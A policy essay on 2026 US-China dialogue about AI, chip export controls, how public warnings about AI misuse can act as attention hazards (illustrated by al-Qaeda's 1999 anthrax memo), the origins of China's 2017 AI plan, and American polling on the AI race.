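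Trade explains more about the form the talks took. The Geneva delegations had come from the White House, the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. In 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and He, a vice premier for economic affairs, took charge. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that they held the first dialogue on AI as part of the eighth round of trade negotiations, which also covered tariffs and the extension of the truce. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, which covers the same briefing by China's commerce ministry, also says they led the AI dialogue.

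Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) lists eight results from Xi's visit to Washington. AI is seventh, after mutual tariff cuts covering $30 billion of goods and just before the loan of two giant pandas to the zoo in Atlanta. Two governments trying to improve relations need results to announce at each summit, and a dialogue on AI is an easy one because it commits neither side to anything. It still has some value, because the officials who will have to use the incident channel in a crisis have at least met.

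Cooperation against drug smuggling, another item on the list, is the best recent evidence that the two governments can work against a common enemy. Their police jointly solved several cases involving new synthetic drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had also brought results. The AI talks have not yet produced comparable practical results against non-state actors.

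But China gave some of its help on drugs in exchange for a lower tariff. Trump had put a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over fentanyl, an opioid that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and at Busan he halved it in return for Chinese action. Fentanyl was mainly an American problem, so China needed a reason like this to help. AI-assisted terrorism threatens both countries, which should make cooperation easier. On the other hand, limits on open-weight models would hurt China's most successful AI companies, while Chinese police could arrest a chemical dealer without slowing down an industry the country depends on.

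The talks only modestly support the idea that a common enemy makes rivals cooperate. Bessent could explain the talks to Americans in an acceptable way by citing the danger from non-state actors, and Chinese experts took that danger seriously. But neither government has publicly given anything up to keep AI from terrorists, and their most specific agreements concern their own armed forces.

### Chips before and after the talks

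The United States eased its chip controls before the talks began and tightened them afterwards. If cooperation against terrorists had improved relations over AI more generally, the controls might have eased as the talks progressed.

The first relaxation of export controls came out of the Busan truce. The United States suspended for a year a new rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China suspended new restrictions on rare earths. In December, Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip. The two governments had not yet agreed to discuss AI's risks, so trade and Nvidia's interest in sales explain these moves much better than fear of terrorists does.

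On November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia, his administration closed a gap in its controls on chip exports. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires data centres abroad that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran and some other countries to identify the people who use their chips. Exporters also need additional licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

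The immediate cause was a scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed earlier restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, the wish for good relations had temporarily weakened a control on chips, but the reason was a fragile trade truce rather than a common enemy.

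According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. So Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while he led the dialogue with China. He saw no contradiction, and said after the Shenzhen summit that the proper restrictions were now in place. China could still buy H200 chips with a licence, but he said it had ordered few because it was trying to build its own.

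Checking who rents powerful chips could also help catch a terrorist, but this rule requires a data centre to identify its users only if it serves particular countries. A data centre with no customers from those countries would not have to check anyone under it, even if one customer were training a model to design pathogens.

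## What the warnings teach adversaries and the public

Nobody who issues a public warning about AI misuse can choose who hears it. Terrorists may learn which weapon to try, a rival government may learn what its competitor values, and voters may learn whom to fear.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an "attention hazard" as the risk that comes from drawing notice to a powerful idea, even one that is already public. An adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces a "vast search task" in finding the best one. A warning can shorten that search. Suppose, for illustration, that a group is considering 50 methods, only one of which would work for it, and needs a month to investigate each. If it investigates them in random order, it will take 25.5 months on average to find the right one. If experts publicly worry about five methods, including the right one,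 the average falls to three months, even though the experts have revealed no technical secret.

Secrecy can attract attention too, because an adversary who notices someone hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom distinguishes attention hazards from "data hazards", such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ. Amodei limited the data hazard in 2023 by giving senators only a coarse summary of Anthropic's biology tests, but he could not avoid the attention hazard because he wanted people to hear that AI might soon help amateurs make biological weapons.

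### The memo on al-Qaeda's computer

The best-known evidence that warnings can attract attackers is a message of April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on biological weapons, and he wrote that al-Qaeda had overlooked such weapons until "the enemy drew our attention to them". Its enemies, he explained, kept worrying in public about how easy it was to make them from ordinary supplies.

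Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, found the message by luck after paying $1,100 for two used computers in Kabul to replace a smashed laptop. Someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell in November 2001, according to ArtsJournal (2004). The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official confirmed al-Qaeda had apparently used one of them. Cullison published the message in The Atlantic in 2004.

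Zawahiri did not say whose worries he had heard. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* suggests William Cohen, then US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half its people. George Tenet, a former CIA director, traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo. Both may be right, if the attack interested al-Qaeda in unconventional weapons generally and American officials then drew its attention to biological ones. Harmouch (2026) describes a longstanding ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden considered a religious duty. If so, the warnings affected al-Qaeda's choice of weapon more than its wish to have one.

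Atif and Zawahiri started their programme, code-named "Yogurt", in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed. A Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, went to Europe for al-Qaeda but failed to get either a deadly strain of anthrax or vaccines against it. Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, then worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it.

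Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda's biological weapons programme got. In 2005 an official American inquiry, the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, found it more advanced than analysts had believed before the war. Some reports said al-Qaeda had isolated a dangerous germ, which the commission called "Agent X", but the commission doubted their reliability. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, thought al-Qaeda had obtained a laboratory and deadly strains of anthrax, according to the Deccan Herald. The commission, however, concluded that al-Qaeda had no large-scale biological weapons capability.

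Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to exaggerate American influence, so his memo is good evidence that a warning can attract an attacker. But it gives only one man's explanation, and nobody can count the groups that heard the same warnings and ignored them, or the attacks that failed because the warnings had led governments to prepare. We therefore can't tell from the memo whether such warnings do more harm than good. Bostrom likes to believe that, on balance, studying catastrophic risks reduces them.

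The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught Zawahiri's attention, but his own programme suggested that they were not. Al-Qaeda was therefore responding partly to an exaggeration, which Bostrom's definition of an information hazard excludes because it covers only true information. An exaggerated warning could even waste terrorists' time on a weapon beyond their ability. Relying on this would be reckless with AI, which might make the exaggeration true. Speakers can reduce the risk by explaining the remaining obstacles, as Sunak's analysts did in 2023 when they wrote about equipment and practical skills.

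Zawahiri could respond to warnings about anthrax by reading scientific journals unobserved, but anyone who responds to a warning about AI by asking a commercial chatbot for help may become visible to the company that runs it. Defenders lose this advantage if the attacker downloads an open-weight model.

### What influenced China's 2017 plan

Governments also learn from what their rivals say and do. Two events in 2016, neither of them a warning about misuse, probably influenced China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

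In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) reports that two professors who advised on the Chinese plan called this a "Sputnik moment" that made officials reconsider their strategy. Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI* also cites two unnamed professors, interviewed by The New York Times. They are probably the same two, so the Quartz article adds little independent support.

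Late that year, the Obama White House published three reports on AI's promise and problems. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, says in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that the reports attracted more attention in China than in the United States. Chinese readers took them as a sign that Washington would soon launch a national strategy. Jeffrey Ding adds that Chinese internet searches for AI rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory and again after the reports.

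Kania also co-wrote *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), an opinion article that compares the American and Chinese documents. Both called for long-term research funding, cooperation with companies, training for AI specialists and measures against AI's risks. Two governments could easily come up with such a list independently. The article also describes similarities in specific policies, which are better evidence of copying.

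The order of events gives some support to the idea that the American reports raised AI's priority in China. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's victory, China announced 15 large science projects, and AI was not among them. It added AI in February 2017, after the reports came out. However, Chinese officials may simply have needed those months to prepare a proposal.

China also had its own reasons for the plan. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to a strategy to find new sources of economic growth, which included the industrial programme Made in China 2025. Ding calls economic benefit the main immediate motive and finds crucial parts of the plan in earlier Chinese policies. American influence therefore probably affected the plan's timing and details more than the basic decision to invest in AI.

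American talk of a race does less to explain the plan, because most of it came afterward. Senator Ted Cruz was an early exception, warning in the autumn of 2016 against "ceding leadership" in AI to China and Russia, according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties*. But the accounts of the plan's origins cite AlphaGo and the White House reports, not speeches like his. The plan is therefore weak evidence for the critics' claim that talking about a race creates one, and better evidence that governments want what a rival seems to value.

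### Separating words from chip controls

China's drive to make its own chips also predates the 2022 controls. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot* traces it to a 1986 plan and says China revived the effort starting in 2014. According to Ding, by 2018 the state was funding favoured chip companies and encouraging takeovers of foreign ones.

American pressure seems to have strengthened China's drive for self-sufficiency. In the first two months of 2021, while American export controls were hurting the phone maker Huawei, Chinese entrepreneurs founded more than 4,350 chip companies. Some founders may have wanted subsidies more than independence. Williams (2025) lists self-sufficiency against "potential" American restrictions among Xi Jinping's aims, which suggests that China is preparing for controls that the United States has not yet imposed.

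Words and export controls can therefore have similar effects, but in different ways. A Chinese factory that can't buy a Dutch machine needs a substitute whatever the Dutch government says, and the Dutch rules did not name China. A hostile speech can make foreign suppliers look unreliable while they are still selling.

Researchers could partly separate the effect of the controls from the effect of the speeches by comparing controlled chips with uncontrolled ones, since buyers of both hear the same speeches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese suppliers' share of the domestic market rose by 30 percentage points for controlled chips and by 10 points for the rest. The 20-point difference would be an estimate of the controls' effect. The other 10 points would include the effects of the speeches, subsidies and ordinary improvement. The comparison would understate the controls' effect if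 some buyers of uncontrolled chips switched because they expected those chips to be controlled next.

In November 2026, Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips, which suggests that relaxing an export control doesn't quickly undo its effect. Less hostile language is also unlikely to undo it while the United States keeps changing what it will sell.

### What a warning about terrorists tells a government

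A warning about terrorists can also show governments how AI could be useful to them. If a model can turn an amateur into a competent hacker, it may also improve a small country's intelligence service. Bostrom notes that just showing that something is possible can encourage others to try it. DeepMind issued no warning when AlphaGo won at Go, but Chinese officials apparently still drew conclusions about their national strategy. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of Mythos was both a warning and a demonstration, and a Chinese think tank responded by asking for access.

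Governments can learn caution from the same warnings. The Chinese standards committee that echoed Biden's executive order in 2024 presented weapons and automated hacking as dangers to guard against, but that doesn't show what the Chinese army concluded from the order.

China probably learns little from American warnings about what AI models can do, because its researchers can test models themselves. A government with few AI specialists may learn more, and could treat a warning as a free expert assessment of what to buy or steal. Naming terrorists instead of a rival state as the adversary does little to prevent this, because the useful information is what the model can do.

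### What Americans believe about the race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to test how messages about an arms race affect the public. They published the results in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All respondents read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning, and some then read one of three short news articles, chosen at random.

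| Message | Person quoted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little change |
| An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement with more military investment fell by 27% |
| The same danger, with an appeal to use AI for all humanity | Stephen Hawking | Little change |

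Zhang and Dafoe then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, which means many people did not think the country had to choose between competing and cooperating.

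Fear of China may still have an effect even though the patriotic message failed, because even the people who read no article had already heard about an arms race. The second and third messages differed in content and speaker, so it's unclear whether people responded to the argument or to Musk. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so it is more useful as a model for new research than as a guide to opinion today.

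Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports on a Gallup poll of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, in which 39% supported developing AI-enabled weapons and 48% opposed it. Support rose to 53% if another country was building them. Although the headline names China, the reported result concerns "another country", so the 14-point rise doesn't measure fear of China in particular.

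In June 2026, 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was, although many were unsure. The best American models were still ahead. Zhang and Dafoe had earlier found a milder form of the belief that China leads, with 52% rating China's AI research above average or best in the world and 46% saying the same of America's. Warnings about China and Chinese products may both have encouraged this belief.

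People's behaviour is also less hostile than the speeches they hear. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's American stores after its release in January 2025. In a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people by American Compass (2026), an advocacy group, 59% thought 25 years of free trade and close economic ties with China had done more good than harm.

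Politicians may be weakening the message by repeating it too often. Blake Moore, a Republican congressman, worried in January 2026 that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace", according to Roll Call. Dan Cassino, who runs a university poll, told the outlet that such talk might make data centres more acceptable to Republicans. But he doubted that voters would accept higher energy prices for the sake of national security, since most weren't accepting that argument about the war in Iran.

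### An experiment that would compare the two fears

None of these polls compares fear of terrorists with fear of China. An experiment could do so by giving randomly assigned groups the same warning with a different adversary, keeping the speaker, the likelihood of an attack and the number of victims constant. One group would read that terrorists might use AI to shut down hospitals, another that the Chinese government might, and a third that unnamed attackers might. A fourth would read about terrorists using a Chinese open-weight model, to see whether a warning about terrorists can turn people against China. A fifth would read no warning. Researchers should repeat the experiment with warnings about an engineered virus, because people may find some combinations of weapon and attacker more believable than others.

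The questions afterwards should make people choose between competition and cooperation, since Zhang and Dafoe found that people will agree to both. For example, researchers could ask whether the United States should share safety tests with China even if this helped Chinese companies, or limit open-weight models even if this slowed American companies. The main result would be whether people who read about terrorists were more willing to work with China than people who read about "attackers".

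Such a study would need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level and with opinion split about evenly, each group needs roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *d*².

Reliably detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 8,000 for all five groups. A survey of 2,000 people divided equally into four groups could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, so Zhang and Dafoe could easily have missed smaller effects. Researchers should also question people again a few weeks later, because opinions that change after one short article may soon change back.
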